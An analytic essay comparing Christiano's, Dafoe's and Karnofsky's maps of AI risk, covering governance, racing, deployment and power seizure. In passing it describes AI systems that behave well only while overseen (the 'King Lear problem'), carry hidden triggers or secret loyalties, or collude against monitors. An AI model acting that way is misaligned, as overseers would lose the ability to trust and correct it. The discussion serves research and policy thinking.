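In footnote 56, which explains why the agenda treats AI safety only briefly, Dafoe writes that safety and governance "can be used as exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" of everything people must do to make AI beneficial. Taken literally, this means that every piece of that work belongs to exactly one of the two fields.

AI safety is a specialised technical field, so governance has to cover everything else if the two categories are to be exhaustive. It therefore includes nuclear deterrence, tax law, public opinion and the moral philosophy of what humanity should want. These subjects have little in common except that they aren't about how to build a safe system.

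The agenda's categories are harder to keep separate. Under AI politics, for example, Dafoe discusses cryptography that could let the police search data for evidence of crime without being able to read the data itself. This is technical work, but its purpose is to protect citizens from their government. Dafoe also describes AI safety as a source of techniques against misuse and "emergent" risks as well as accidents, so equating safety with accidents and governance with systemic risks misreads the agenda.

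The phrase "can be used as" makes the footnote a suggestion for sorting work, and a reasonable one as a rough division of labour. It doesn't imply that the two categories are equally large or important. It is also consistent with placing AI safety inside the technical landscape, since people who work on governance need to know the results of safety research even if they don't do any themselves.

### Are the right institutions enough?

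The agenda's boldest claim is that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with the four sources of catastrophe. Misaligned AI is one of the four, and Dafoe says that the right institutions could radically reduce these risks and "plausibly" eliminate them. He might seem to expect too much of institutions, much as critics accuse some alignment researchers of thinking that everything will go well once AI is aligned.

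Dafoe's institutions would still need alignment research, whereas someone who thinks alignment is enough sees no need for governance. Dafoe defines the aim of governance as giving the people who build and use AI the goals, incentives, time, training and resources to do so for everyone's benefit. Good institutions would fund safety research and hold back dangerous systems until that research had succeeded.

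But no institution can guarantee a scientific discovery. If alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, governments might have to prevent everyone from building superintelligence for decades. This could keep people safe, but they would give up many of AI's benefits. The claim that institutions are sufficient is therefore more convincing for avoiding catastrophe than for making AI go well in the full sense.

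Dafoe supports the claim mainly by arguing that all four risks involve negative externalities, which are harms to people other than those responsible. A factory that pollutes a river has too little reason to stop if only the towns downstream suffer, so someone has to regulate it. This is a good argument that the world needs institutions, but a weaker one that institutions would be enough. Dafoe says these externalities are especially hard to manage because they are extreme, complex and spread across borders and generations. Misaligned AI also fits the pattern imperfectly, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill its developers too.

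Much also depends on what "right" means. If the right institutions are whichever ones would deal with the risks, they would be sufficient by definition, and the difficult question is whether anyone can build them.

Dafoe uses almost the same words when he discusses races, where he worries that great caution before deployment may be close to necessary and sufficient for safety and alignment. The two passages are compatible because institutions could end a race, which would let developers be cautious and give researchers time to make the systems safe. But if the research failed, caution would help only until someone deployed a system.

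Dafoe is more guarded in the 2020 essay, where he writes that safety research and the management of competition are sometimes substitutes, so progress on one reduces the need for the other. They can also be complements, as when better technical verification methods make a treaty possible. If alignment research can do some of what institutions do, those institutions are less necessary for avoiding misaligned AI, but the research would not help against a dictator whose weapons are already aligned.

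In the later overview, Dafoe says that the world may ultimately need strong global institutions to escape the worst risks of great-power competition, but warns that they could concentrate too much power and, at the extreme, lead to global totalitarianism. An institution strong enough to prevent one of his four catastrophes could therefore cause another. Dafoe already recognises this problem in the 2018 agenda, where he asks which arrangements would stabilise the world while infringing on people's freedom as little as possible.

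### How Dafoe redrew the field

Dafoe began revising his map within months. For a talk on 5 January 2019, he added policy as a fourth cluster, meaning the work of turning long-term goals into concrete near-term action. He still placed AI safety in the technical landscape, but he also listed safety and alignment among the political challenges from near-term AI, under "politics of algorithms", next to privacy and fairness.

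The 2020 essay starts from three pictures of advanced AI. One is a superintelligent agent far more capable than people. Another is an "ecology" of many different systems, some of which resemble services or corporations more than individual agents. The last is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes wages, weapons and surveillance even if no single system is very powerful. Dafoe writes that superintelligence is a sufficient condition for existential risk but not a necessary one.

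The choice of picture affects where money should go. Someone who expects a superintelligence soon has reason to concentrate on safety research and on the few labs likely to build it. In the other two pictures, the danger and the chances to reduce it are spread more widely, and the work needs economists, diplomats and military experts. Dafoe compared this with preventing cancer, where policies against smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. He was too uncertain to rely on one picture, so he recommended a broad portfolio.

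Dafoe also changed how he described the purpose of the research. The 2018 agenda reads as a list of questions to answer, but in the essay he estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research comes from things other than the answers, such as trained experts with credibility and good connections. He predicts that any detailed plan for international control of AI written years in advance will almost certainly fail, and he sees the benefit in having people ready who have thought about the problem. He thinks research results account for more of the value in AI safety, though still less than half.

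The later overview is the first chapter of *The Oxford handbook of AI governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024). It again has four groups of risks, but totalitarianism is now part of a broader group that includes inequality and social turbulence. Misaligned AI now belongs to "the problems of control, alignment, and political order".

The new name reflects an analogy with the trouble societies have always had controlling powerful organisations such as armies and corporations. President Kennedy, for example, struggled with his own military chiefs during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims may differ. With advanced AI, the agent may also be far more intelligent than the principal, who may not even know what questions to ask.

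Dafoe concludes that alignment research, which AI researchers were doing almost entirely on their own, would benefit from experts in social science and governance. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote's two exclusive categories, since studying oversight and whistleblowing would now contribute to alignment itself. But he had already noted in 2018 that the analogy with corporations is limited, because the authorities that police corporations are about as intelligent as the corporations, while people may not be as intelligent as a superintelligence.

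Dafoe is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said his team tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, advises on policy and regulation, and plans for what more powerful AI might bring. A separate team does most of the alignment work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. Rohin Shah also summarised Christiano's tree.

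In the same interview, Dafoe discussed an argument he calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", which would make most of his 2018 agenda unnecessary. If very advanced AI systems turn out to be extremely good at cooperating, people could concentrate on making them safe and aligned, and the systems would then solve problems such as arms races. He said that Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, had made the case for this.

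Dafoe doubts that cooperation will come so easily. People can often guess what other people want, but AI systems may have much stranger goals. They could also contain hidden triggers that completely change their behaviour, so one system might not be able to trust another even after inspecting its internal workings. He therefore favours early research on AI that is good at finding and keeping agreements, and he helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation to support it.

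Dafoe acknowledged that research on making AI systems better at cooperating could make alignment harder. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to watch each other, and systems that cooperate better might also be better at colluding against the people in charge. He called this probably one of the biggest downsides of the research, but still thought it worth pursuing because he considers global coordination so important.

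## What do Karnofsky's writings put beside alignment?

Dafoe wrote for researchers choosing a question to study, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and later chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote for people deciding what to do, including where to work and what to fund. On his blog, in 2021 he ranked possible outcomes, in 2022 he listed what careful AI developers would have to do, and in early 2023 he listed the issues AI could raise for society. Alignment comes first in all three, but the other entries differ, and he never drew a single map of the whole problem.

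### Four outcomes from worst to best

Karnofsky starts from the possibility of AI that he calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", which he expects to bring an explosion of new technology. One result might be digital people, simulations of human minds that he argues would probably be conscious and deserve human rights. They could copy themselves like software and would not have to age or die, so a society of digital people could be extremely stable, whether it had a good government or a dictatorship.

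In his September 2021 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky puts four versions of this transition in order:

- Worst: misaligned AI
- Next-worst: adversarial technological maturity
- Second-best: negotiation and governance
- Best: reflection

In the worst case, AI systems spread through space in pursuit of their own objectives and sideline humanity or drive it extinct.

Under adversarial technological maturity, rivals control AI systems that are not misaligned. Each country or coalition can multiply its digital population without limit, and each fears that the others will claim most of the galaxy if it hesitates. Some may attack early because they suspect a rival of planning to rule forever. A single digital person and its copies could end up permanently controlling a large part of the galaxy. Karnofsky adds that this could be worse than misaligned AI if power went to people who deliberately inflict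 suffering.

Countries might avoid such a contest by negotiating in advance. For example, they could agree on how many digital people each may create and which region of space they may occupy, with legal protection for the digital people. The best outcome requires still more coordination, because everyone would have to delay irreversible steps while humanity decided what it wanted. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this period the "Long Reflection". Karnofsky admits that hardly anyone has discussed how it would work, or whether it could reach a reasonably fair result.

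Karnofsky names two conditions for a good future besides avoiding misaligned AI. People should not use advanced AI against each other, unless doing so prevents something worse, and the key players must coordinate well enough to take their time. Trust between governments would help with both conditions and with alignment.

### Caution and competition

Karnofsky describes two "frames" for thinking about what to do. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people develop something like PASTA too fast or too recklessly. Someone with this view might set up an AI version of Pugwash, the international conference that aims to reduce the risk of military conflict. They might also discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, or ask AI companies to think harder before publishing results.

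In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops advanced AI first. The leading government and the people who run the leading companies could make many of the crucial decisions about a flood of new technologies. Someone who thinks this way might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or help a company with wise leaders move faster.

Competition in this sense is a strategy for the years before advanced AI arrives, whereas adversarial technological maturity is a situation that might follow. A government could compete hard, gain a long lead and then use it to prevent the later struggle. A cautious person might also favour haste now, so that one country has enough of a lead to slow down when the dangerous systems arrive. But the frames usually lead to opposite recommendations.

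On Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives serious weight to both the competition and caution frames but fears that people will overrate competition. They find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to prevent sloppy design from causing a disaster for everyone, and they are likely to be too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company can also be lucrative, while caution seldom is, and misaligned AI sounds like science fiction.

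These are reasons to expect a bias, but they do not show how large it is or which frame is right. A person who already worries a lot about misaligned AI may need no correction.

### The question that weighs the two frames

Karnofsky thinks the choice between the frames depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, researchers need a lot of time and a race could be fatal. If it is easy, whoever develops advanced AI first will probably be able to use it effectively, so it matters more who that is.

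Haste can be good if alignment is easy and bad if it is hard, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose haste raises a favoured country's chance of leading from 50% to 70%. A future in which that country leads is worth 100, one in which its rival leads is worth 50, and one run by misaligned AI is worth 0. If alignment is easy, haste might raise the risk of misaligned AI only from 1% to 2%, and the expected value of the future would rise from about 74 to 83. If alignment is hard, haste might raise that risk from 40% to 60%, and the expected value would fall from 45 to 34.

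The result also depends on how good a future led by the rival would be. If that future is worth nothing, haste lowers the expected value by only 2 points, from 30 to 28, even when alignment is hard. Someone who exaggerates the rival's faults will therefore find haste more attractive than it is.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky cites an informal survey to show how little agreement there is about the difficulty of alignment. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The other asked the same about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Karnofsky reports that the answers ranged from below 5% to above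 95%, with "just about everything in between". The median was 20% for the question about research and 30% for the one about intentions.

Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did came largely from organisations already concerned about AI risk, so the medians are a poor guide to wider expert opinion. The range is more useful, because Karnofsky only needed to show that well-informed people disagree. He also mentions a more detailed private survey about the chance of "doom" before 2070 from this type of problem, with answers from below 1% to above 50%.

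Karnofsky notes that people gave similar answers to the two questions, with some exceptions. Two respondents thought that preventing misaligned AI was partly a non-technical job. One put the risk from too little technical research at 20% and the risk from AI that defies its deployers' intentions at 90%. This person thought that technical research was necessary but not sufficient, and that success would take a much broader effort. The other, who answered 20% and 50%, considered work on deployment really important and did not count it as technical research.

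Karnofsky asks several questions that even a clear answer about alignment would leave open. He asks how soon transformative AI will arrive, how suddenly its abilities will grow, and whether governments or private companies should build it. He also asks what a government should do if it gains the power to speed up science dramatically.

### What helps in either frame

Some work seems valuable to Karnofsky whichever frame is right. Technical alignment research could reduce the risk of misaligned AI or show how large the risk is. Strategy research could answer some of the open questions. People can try to make their own governments more thoughtful and inclusive, which would help if one of those governments ended up in the lead. They can also spread the relevant ideas so that more people in companies and governments take the alignment problem seriously and care about the whole world's future.

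Karnofsky is less hopeful about money. He writes that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let everyone "breathe easy", because too few people understand the problem well enough to know how to use the money.

Technical research may be less safe than it looks here. One of Karnofsky's examples is training AI with human feedback to write better summaries. This applies the method Christiano helped invent, and it carries the same risk of speeding up the race that people in the caution frame want to slow.

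### Six issues

Karnofsky returned to the wider problem in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, published in early 2023 after several pieces about misaligned AI alone. He begins with a view he rejects, which is that AI will bring the same future sooner, so nobody needs to prepare for anything in particular. He does think it a good starting point, because it rules out a list of everything that might happen. He wants only issues where the right preparation could make a large and lasting difference. His list has six:

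- Misaligned AI
- Power imbalances
- Early applications of AI
- New life forms
- Persistent policies and norms
- Speed of development

A short lead in AI could create power imbalances. If AI packs hundreds of years of progress into a few months, a country that gets it a few months early could have technology effectively centuries ahead of everyone else's. Karnofsky compares this to when a few smallish European states took over much of the world. Two evenly matched countries might agree in advance to share their territory and resources, but he does not know how anyone would enforce the agreement.

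He also worries about the opposite problem, in which dangerous abilities spread too widely. His example comes from Bostrom, who imagined home biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions of people. An agreement to share AI with every country would reduce the first danger and could increase this one.

The early applications of AI might matter because of the order in which abilities arrive. If AI becomes a powerful tool of persuasion before it can do much for science, it could throw society into confusion just when people need to make difficult decisions about more powerful systems. Karnofsky suggests trying to make sure people use early systems for education and finding the truth.

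New life forms would raise problems for laws that assume one body and one vote per person. If someone can copy a digital person billions of times and every copy can vote, that person could win any election. Lawmakers could restrict copying or voting, and Karnofsky leaves open which would be better. He also imagines someone creating billions of minds designed to promote communism or libertarianism. Such a population could change the future drastically if it kept copying itself, and it would be hard to undo once its members had rights.

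Some policies and norms may survive even very fast technological change. A society's treatment of animals, whether good or bad, might persist through an explosion of new technology, so changing attitudes beforehand could have a lasting effect. Karnofsky is less convinced by introducing a universal basic income now to prepare for mass unemployment. He doubts that AI-driven unemployment will be so large a problem, and he sees no clear reason why the policy would be easier to pass before people lose their jobs than afterwards.

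The speed of AI development could be a problem in itself. For instance, a parliament that takes two years to regulate a new kind of weapon can keep up with one every decade, but not with ten a year. Each company or country has a reason to keep pace with the others, so Karnofsky suggests agreements or regulations that slow everyone down.

Karnofsky expects his list to be far from complete. Compared with the 2021 ranking, it devotes much more space to issues that neither a better alignment method nor a peace treaty would settle, such as who may vote and how people treat animals.

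### The deployment problem

A few weeks earlier, in December, Karnofsky (2022) had taken up a narrower problem in *Racing through a minefield*: what a company should do if it is about to develop extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. If it hurries, it may cause a global catastrophe, but if it waits, a less careful company may cause one instead. He calls this the deployment problem and compares it to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the runners.

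A company that aligned its own systems would still have to worry about other developers' systems. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers and governments will together be strong enough to contain the careless ones, by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic harm. Careful companies would therefore have to stay near the front of AI development, since a company that gave it up would probably have less powerful systems than the people it needed to contain. Besides alignment, he lists five kinds of work.

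One of the things Karnofsky puts beside alignment is threat assessment, which means finding out how dangerous AI systems are and showing others the danger. Ordinary use may not reveal the danger. If developers punish a system whenever they catch it misbehaving, they may teach it to behave well only while they can still stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because it is hard to tell how people will treat you once they hold power if you have only seen how they treat you while you hold it. Testers might alter a system's internal workings so that it seems to have a chance to take over, and then see whether it tries. If the danger turned out to be low, careful developers could proceed with more confidence.

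Developers would also have to avoid racing each other. Karnofsky imagines two companies that would both love to slow down but each fear that the other is less careful. They could share safety research or even merge, though they would have to design the deal to comply with antitrust law.

Careful AI developers would need to share information selectively. They should spread new safety techniques widely, but careless rivals might work harder if they heard about an impressive ability. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they make up most of the finished system. They need especially strong protection because government hackers who copied them would in effect have stolen the AI.

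Global monitoring goes further, because it involves stopping other people's dangerous projects. It might begin with companies promising not to deploy systems that fail certain tests. New companies would feel pressure to make the same promise, and governments could later write the tests into laws and treaties. Karnofsky compares the final stage to American efforts to detect other countries' nuclear weapons programmes without asking their permission. To stop a dangerous AI project, a government might use sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force.

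The last kind of work is defensive deployment. A careful company should put its AI to use quickly once the AI is safe enough. Safe AI could repair security holes before dangerous AI exploits them, compete with dangerous AI for money and allies, and help with alignment research and monitoring.

This advice depends on a judgement that companies will find hard to make impartially. In a footnote, Karnofsky warns that developers can easily believe their own systems are safer than other people's and that they should therefore go ahead. A careless company could sincerely describe its rush to market as defensive deployment.

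Karnofsky thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, which is at the top of the range for what Dafoe called the easy view. The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will make the extra effort. If ten companies each had a 90% chance of making it and decided independently, the chance that all ten would is only about 35%. Karnofsky therefore looks for ways to contain careless developers rather than relying on everyone to be careful.

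Most work on the deployment problem is not technical alignment research, but all of it aims to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Someone could spend a career on treaties and inspections and still be working on the first of Karnofsky's six issues. The deployment problem barely covers voting rights for digital people or the treatment of animals.

### Why Karnofsky put misalignment first

Karnofsky chooses among the six issues by asking whether anyone can be confident today about what to aim for in a radically different future. On Cold Takes, he names two aims he thinks pass this test: preventing AI systems from defeating humanity in pursuit of their own goals, and having good decision-makers make the key decisions. These correspond to caution and competition, respectively. He doubts that anyone can yet give answers that will still seem right later about which digital minds should have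 rights or which uses of AI should come first.

Having good decision-makers is a clear aim, but it is hard to know who they are. Karnofsky has seen two companies each claim that, for the good of the world, it must build transformative AI before the other. People's behavior today is weak evidence of how they would use enormous power. He suggests trusting those willing to hurt their own chances of leading in order to reduce everyone's risk from misaligned AI.

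Karnofsky has doubts about acting on a preference for non-authoritarian countries, though the preference itself might seem easier. If campaigners persuade American officials that AI is vital to national power, the government might start a national project focused only on speed. Other governments might respond with their own projects, and some might be better at mobilising public money quickly.

Karnofsky gives several other reasons for concentrating on misalignment. He thinks it is likely unless people take specific steps to prevent it. He expects prevention to be difficult but sees real hope of success, especially if more people come to understand the danger. He thinks people underrate the problem compared with the simpler wish to see their own side win. He also says the other issues seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity.

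An issue can be enormous and unsolved and still fail the test because nobody knows what a good solution would look like. Karnofsky wishes people thought more about early applications, laws for new life forms and lasting policies, and he writes that "a huge range of potential risks" get too little attention. The guide to his AI writings on Cold Takes has six key pieces on misaligned AI and one on all the other high-stakes risks. He says the last piece touches on many issues that seem very important but have had almost no attention.

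The test may also be too strict. People can fund philosophers and lawyers to study which digital minds should have rights before anyone knows the answer, and Karnofsky had recommended research of that sort in 2021. Some modest aims already seem safe enough. For example, it is hard to imagine later generations regretting a rule against deliberately creating billions of minds that only suffer.

Karnofsky's priorities also rest on a judgement he explains in an appendix. He guesses that if people avoid the worst catastrophes and handle everything else neither brilliantly nor terribly, life in the long run is more likely to be better than today than worse. His reasons are that health and wealth have improved greatly over the past two centuries, and that with enough technology it might cost very little to give everyone a good life. But he also says that a single ruler might control the world, or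 that the most productive companies might be those that copy their best workers just before a shift and never give the copies any leisure. He is very far from confident that such futures are unlikely, and someone who thought them likely would have more reason to work on the other issues now.

*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview with Karnofsky, includes a section titled "Misaligned AI might not kill us all, and aligned AI could be catastrophic".

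### What he has said since joining Anthropic

Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His wife is a co-founder and its president, so he has a large financial stake in its success. This is a reason to read with some care his later views on what AI companies should do, though it is less obvious how it would bias his comparison of different risks.

Karnofsky has come to see the risk of a person or small group using AI to seize power as closer to the risk from misalignment. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he said such a takeover was somewhat less likely than one by AI itself, but "maybe not by that much". He thought it might also be worse, because human rulers seem more likely than AI systems to want others to suffer. He concluded that the two risks were "in the ballpark of each other" and that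 misalignment was probably still the bigger one. He also thought his community had been a little too focused on misalignment.

Such a seizure could happen if a head of state moves faster and more recklessly than others to put AI in charge of the armed forces. It could also happen if someone inside an AI company, or a hacker, trains a secret loyalty into a model that later spreads through the economy and the military. That model could still be aligned, in Christiano's sense, with the person it secretly serves.

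Karnofsky's proposed defences combine engineering with company rules. He thinks nobody, including the chief executive, should be able to train a model without explaining the purpose to someone else and showing them the training data. Models could also refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. He is unsure whether they should also report the plotters, because they would sometimes accuse innocent people. He said he had many ideas for reducing the risk, but no plan to bring it below 1%.

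The interview also makes the 2023 confidence test look less restrictive. The 39 projects that Karnofsky wanted to see included policies on the welfare of AI models and on relationships between people and AI. One simple measure, letting a model leave a conversation, doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI systems should vote, or even whether they are conscious.

Karnofsky had moved away from his picture of an AI race between two companies that would both love to slow down. He told 80,000 Hours that too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and that these companies would welcome a rival's decision to stop. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns left the industry. He still thought the world should move much more slowly, and that the risk could not become truly low unless government policy played an important role. But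 he saw more immediate promise in persuading companies to accept cheap safety measures, much as farm animal campaigners had persuaded food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs.

In February 2026, Karnofsky defended a new version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which follows from this view. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that he led its development. The old version had given many people the impression that Anthropic would stop unilaterally if it could not make its systems safe enough. The new one drops that implied promise and keeps a set of recommendations for the whole industry.

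In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that a company acting alone could pause for years without persuading anyone else to do so. One difficulty is a long "grey zone" in which nobody can show whether the risk is low or high. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its models would give novices little help with chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. A pause then might have looked like a false alarm. He also felt that the old policy put enormous pressure on staff to judge models less capable than they were, because judging them more capable could have forced the company to stop.

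This is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to trust companies that are willing to fall behind for the sake of safety. A critic could say that Anthropic gave up a promise of that kind. Karnofsky would presumably answer that falling behind shows good judgement only if it makes the world safer, and that a pause by one company probably would not. That answer is reasonable if other developers would carry on, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence for telling careful companies from careless ones.

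Karnofsky accepts that regulators may conclude from the change that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and he agrees with that conclusion. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there is still very high uncertainty about how large the risks from misaligned AI are and how to reduce them, a question on which he had based so much in 2021.

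## Do the three maps divide the problem in the same way?

Christiano, Dafoe and Karnofsky all treat alignment as one part of the problem, but they set its boundaries differently, partly because each was dividing something different. Christiano divided a goal into subgoals. Dafoe divided a field of research into clusters where he expected "the density of conversation" to be greatest, so his boundaries depend on which researchers need to talk to each other. Karnofsky collected issues worth preparing for now.

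### The branches side by side

The list of six issues that Karnofsky published in early 2023 covers a wider range than his other lists, so it is the easiest to compare with the other two maps.

| Subject | Christiano's tree | Dafoe's agenda | Karnofsky's six issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI that tries to do what people intend | Make AI aligned: reduce the alignment tax | AI safety | Misaligned AI |
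| Getting developers to accept the cost of alignment | Make AI aligned: pay the alignment tax | International security | Misaligned AI |
| Making AI reliable at what it tries to do | Make AI competent | AI safety | No heading |
| Predicting what AI will be able to do, and when | No heading | Mapping technical possibilities; assessing AI progress | No heading |
| Influencing which uses of AI come first | Coping with impacts | Mapping technical possibilities | Early applications of AI |
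| Power within a country | Coping with impacts | Domestic and mass politics | No heading |
| Power and war between countries | Coping with impacts | International security | Power imbalances |
| Wealth and jobs | Coping with impacts | Domestic and mass politics; international political economy | Persistent policies and norms, in part |
| Limiting the pace of change | Coping with impacts | International security, in part | Speed of development |
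| Rules and values that will last | Coping with impacts | Institutions and mechanisms, in part | Persistent policies and norms |
| Rights of digital minds | Coping with impacts | No heading | New life forms |
| What humanity should want | No heading | Values and principles; positive visions | No heading |

Christiano's column looks fuller than it is because coping with impacts is a single box with nothing below it. A subject such as jobs fits there only because nothing excludes it. Only Dafoe's agenda has headings for forecasting and for the question of what humanity should want, and only Karnofsky's list has one for digital minds.

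A map can leave out a problem that its author takes seriously. Christiano's tree has no box for the danger that humanity will go wrong in working out what it wants, yet he told AXRP that, leaving misalignment aside, this was what scared him most about the early transition to AI. He worried that once AI does much of the thinking, people may end up with values they would not have chosen, and that by then they will be content with them. "Are we happy with the people we become?" he asked. He compared the problem to alignment because humanity would not get many tries at it.

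Karnofsky touched on a similar question in 2021, when he ranked a long period of reflection as the best outcome. But he was describing a future to hope for, whereas Dafoe wanted researchers to start working on the question immediately.

### Four failures on three maps

Suppose a government uses an AI system to read everyone's messages and pick out the people most likely to organise a protest. The police detain them the day before, and the ruling party never faces a serious challenge again. The system tried to do what the government wanted and did it well, so on Christiano's tree the failure belongs under coping. *Alignment is not all you need*, a LessWrong post, also treats this kind of problem as separate. It assumes people have already solved malfunctions, common misuse, alignment and global coordination, and it still lists a "power distribution problem".

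Dafoe's agenda covers this failure in several places. Robust totalitarianism is one of his four catastrophes, and surveillance and repression each have a subsection under domestic politics. Preventing it falls partly under ideal governance, where he asks for institutions that resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority. He lists protections that countries already use, such as free elections, independent courts and federalism.

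The same failure fits Karnofsky's list badly. His power imbalances are between countries or coalitions, while this government has gained power over its own citizens. He mentions related dangers on Cold Takes. For example, whoever sets up a virtual world for digital people could program it to return to an earlier state if someone else came to power. His appendix also discusses rule by one person but deliberately leaves aside any special role for AI.

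A different kind of failure would occur if an AI that watches satellite images for missile launches mistook sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust and sincerely warned its commanders of an attack. On Christiano's tree, this is a failure of competence. Dafoe puts it under AI safety, where reliability is one of the properties people will want. He cites a military report that describes deep learning as "weak on the 'ilities'", which include reliability, maintainability and verifiability. His AI safety section therefore covers much of what Christiano puts in two top-level boxes.

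Karnofsky has no heading for the false alarm. It doesn't fit his description of misaligned AI, because the system has no goals of its own that conflict with its commanders'. A rule keeping AI out of warning systems until it is more reliable might count as work on early applications, though his own examples of those are persuasion and education.

Aligned and competent systems could also create a crisis between two rival states. One state's system moves missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. The other state's system classifies this as a possible preparation for attack and puts its forces on alert, which gives the first system a reason to take further precautions. Within an hour, both governments are close to a war that neither wanted. Dafoe would classify this as a systemic risk under international security.

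On Christiano's tree, the war belongs under coping, but some of the work that might prevent it belongs under competence. Christiano said on AXRP that he classifies research problems differently from causes of disaster. Researchers could make AI systems more competent at cooperating with each other or defusing conflicts, which would reduce a danger that remains even when the systems are aligned and competent in the ordinary sense.

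Christiano also thought that whether to call such a war an AI risk was partly a matter of "accounting". If AI speeds up history so much that centuries of change take a few years, people may say that their crazy AI started a nuclear war. For the AI systems, many generations of change would have passed, and the war would be one of many coordination problems they had faced. He compared calling the war an AI risk to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought this way of counting was reasonable, but it makes a great many risks into AI risks.

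Karnofsky's closest heading is again power imbalances, although neither state has a lead over the other. The heading on the speed of development fits about as well, because events moved too fast for people to stop them.

Finally, suppose a company creates billions of conscious digital workers, and no law protects them from being overworked, copied or deleted. This clearly falls under Karnofsky's category of new life forms. On Cold Takes he asks whether it should be illegal to create AI systems or digital people that will predictably suffer a lot, and how much suffering would be too much.

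The digital workers could fit under coping in Christiano's tree, at least if "going well" includes their welfare. He has also called the mistreatment of simulated minds a borderline case for his narrow definition of alignment. Some of these problems may arise after the period he was planning for. He told AXRP that many later risks are in some sense "not our risks to deal with", because a civilisation largely run by AI systems will face them.

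Dafoe's agenda has no heading for the digital workers, although he had worked on the subject. His paper with Bostrom and Flynn has a section on population, with one aim about preventing the mistreatment of digital minds and another about controlling how many new beings people create. Dafoe lists eleven of the paper's aims in the agenda, but not these two. The stakeholders he names under values and principles are publics, cultural groups, AI researchers, elites, governments and corporations. A researcher could still raise digital minds there by asking whose interests should count, but that question is not in the agenda.

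### Did alignment fail?

Two people could agree on every fact about the protest system and still disagree about whether alignment failed. Someone using Christiano's definition would say it succeeded, because the system was trying to do what its operator wanted. Someone who calls a system aligned only if it acts on the values of humanity as a whole, one of the possibilities Burden et al. allow, would say it failed.

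Even a single author's wording can fit both answers. One of the catastrophes Dafoe lists is superhuman AI that is "not fully aligned with human values". Taken literally, this could include a powerful system that helps a dictator crush the public. But he lists totalitarianism separately, so he probably meant AI that nobody controls.

In the case of the digital workers, the broader meaning of alignment comes from an argument for working on alignment before consciousness. According to *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a sufficiently general solution to alignment would hopefully protect conscious machines too, because people care about the suffering and happiness of minds in general. A system that shared and promoted people's values would look after such minds, including itself if it were conscious. On this view, billions of unprotected digital workers would be evidence that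 nobody had solved alignment. The argument depends on people caring about digital minds, because an AI that faithfully shared the values of an indifferent public would not protect them.

Others define success as avoiding certain outcomes. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's first condition for solving the problem is avoiding a bad form of AI takeover. None of the four failures involves AI seizing power from people, so all of them could happen in a world that met this condition.

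The false alarm shows that people sometimes need more facts before they can place a failure on Christiano's tree. Suppose engineers had trained the warning system with a penalty of 100 for missing a real attack and 1 for a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of an attack, the expected penalty is 100*p* for staying silent and 1 − *p* for raising the alarm, so the system will raise the alarm whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. If the commanders wanted an alarm only when an attack was likely, the engineers gave the system the wrong objective, which is a problem of outer alignment. Yet the commanders would have heard the same alarm as before.

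An investigator using Christiano's tree would have to find out whether the system misjudged the clouds, applied the wrong threshold, or did both. Christiano says of his terms that "the definitions definitely aren't crisp". An investigator using Dafoe's agenda could put either fault under AI safety, but would still need to know which one had occurred to fix it.

The borders also change how much work on alignment there appears to be. Suppose a foundation spends its money as follows:

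- $50 million on technical alignment research
- $10 million on making AI more reliable
- $25 million on persuading developers and governments to accept the cost of alignment
- $15 million on jobs, surveillance and the rights of digital minds

Under Christiano's tree, $75 million counts as alignment spending, because the alignment branch includes getting people to pay the alignment tax. Under Dafoe's agenda, $60 million counts as AI safety and $40 million as governance. A critic who says the foundation spends three-quarters of its money on alignment and a defender who says it spends half on technical alignment would both be right.

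Shah noticed that paying the tax and coping overlap, which makes such counts even harder. If the foundation's $25 million funded a treaty office that also worked on preventing war, some of the money would belong under coping, and nobody could say exactly how much.

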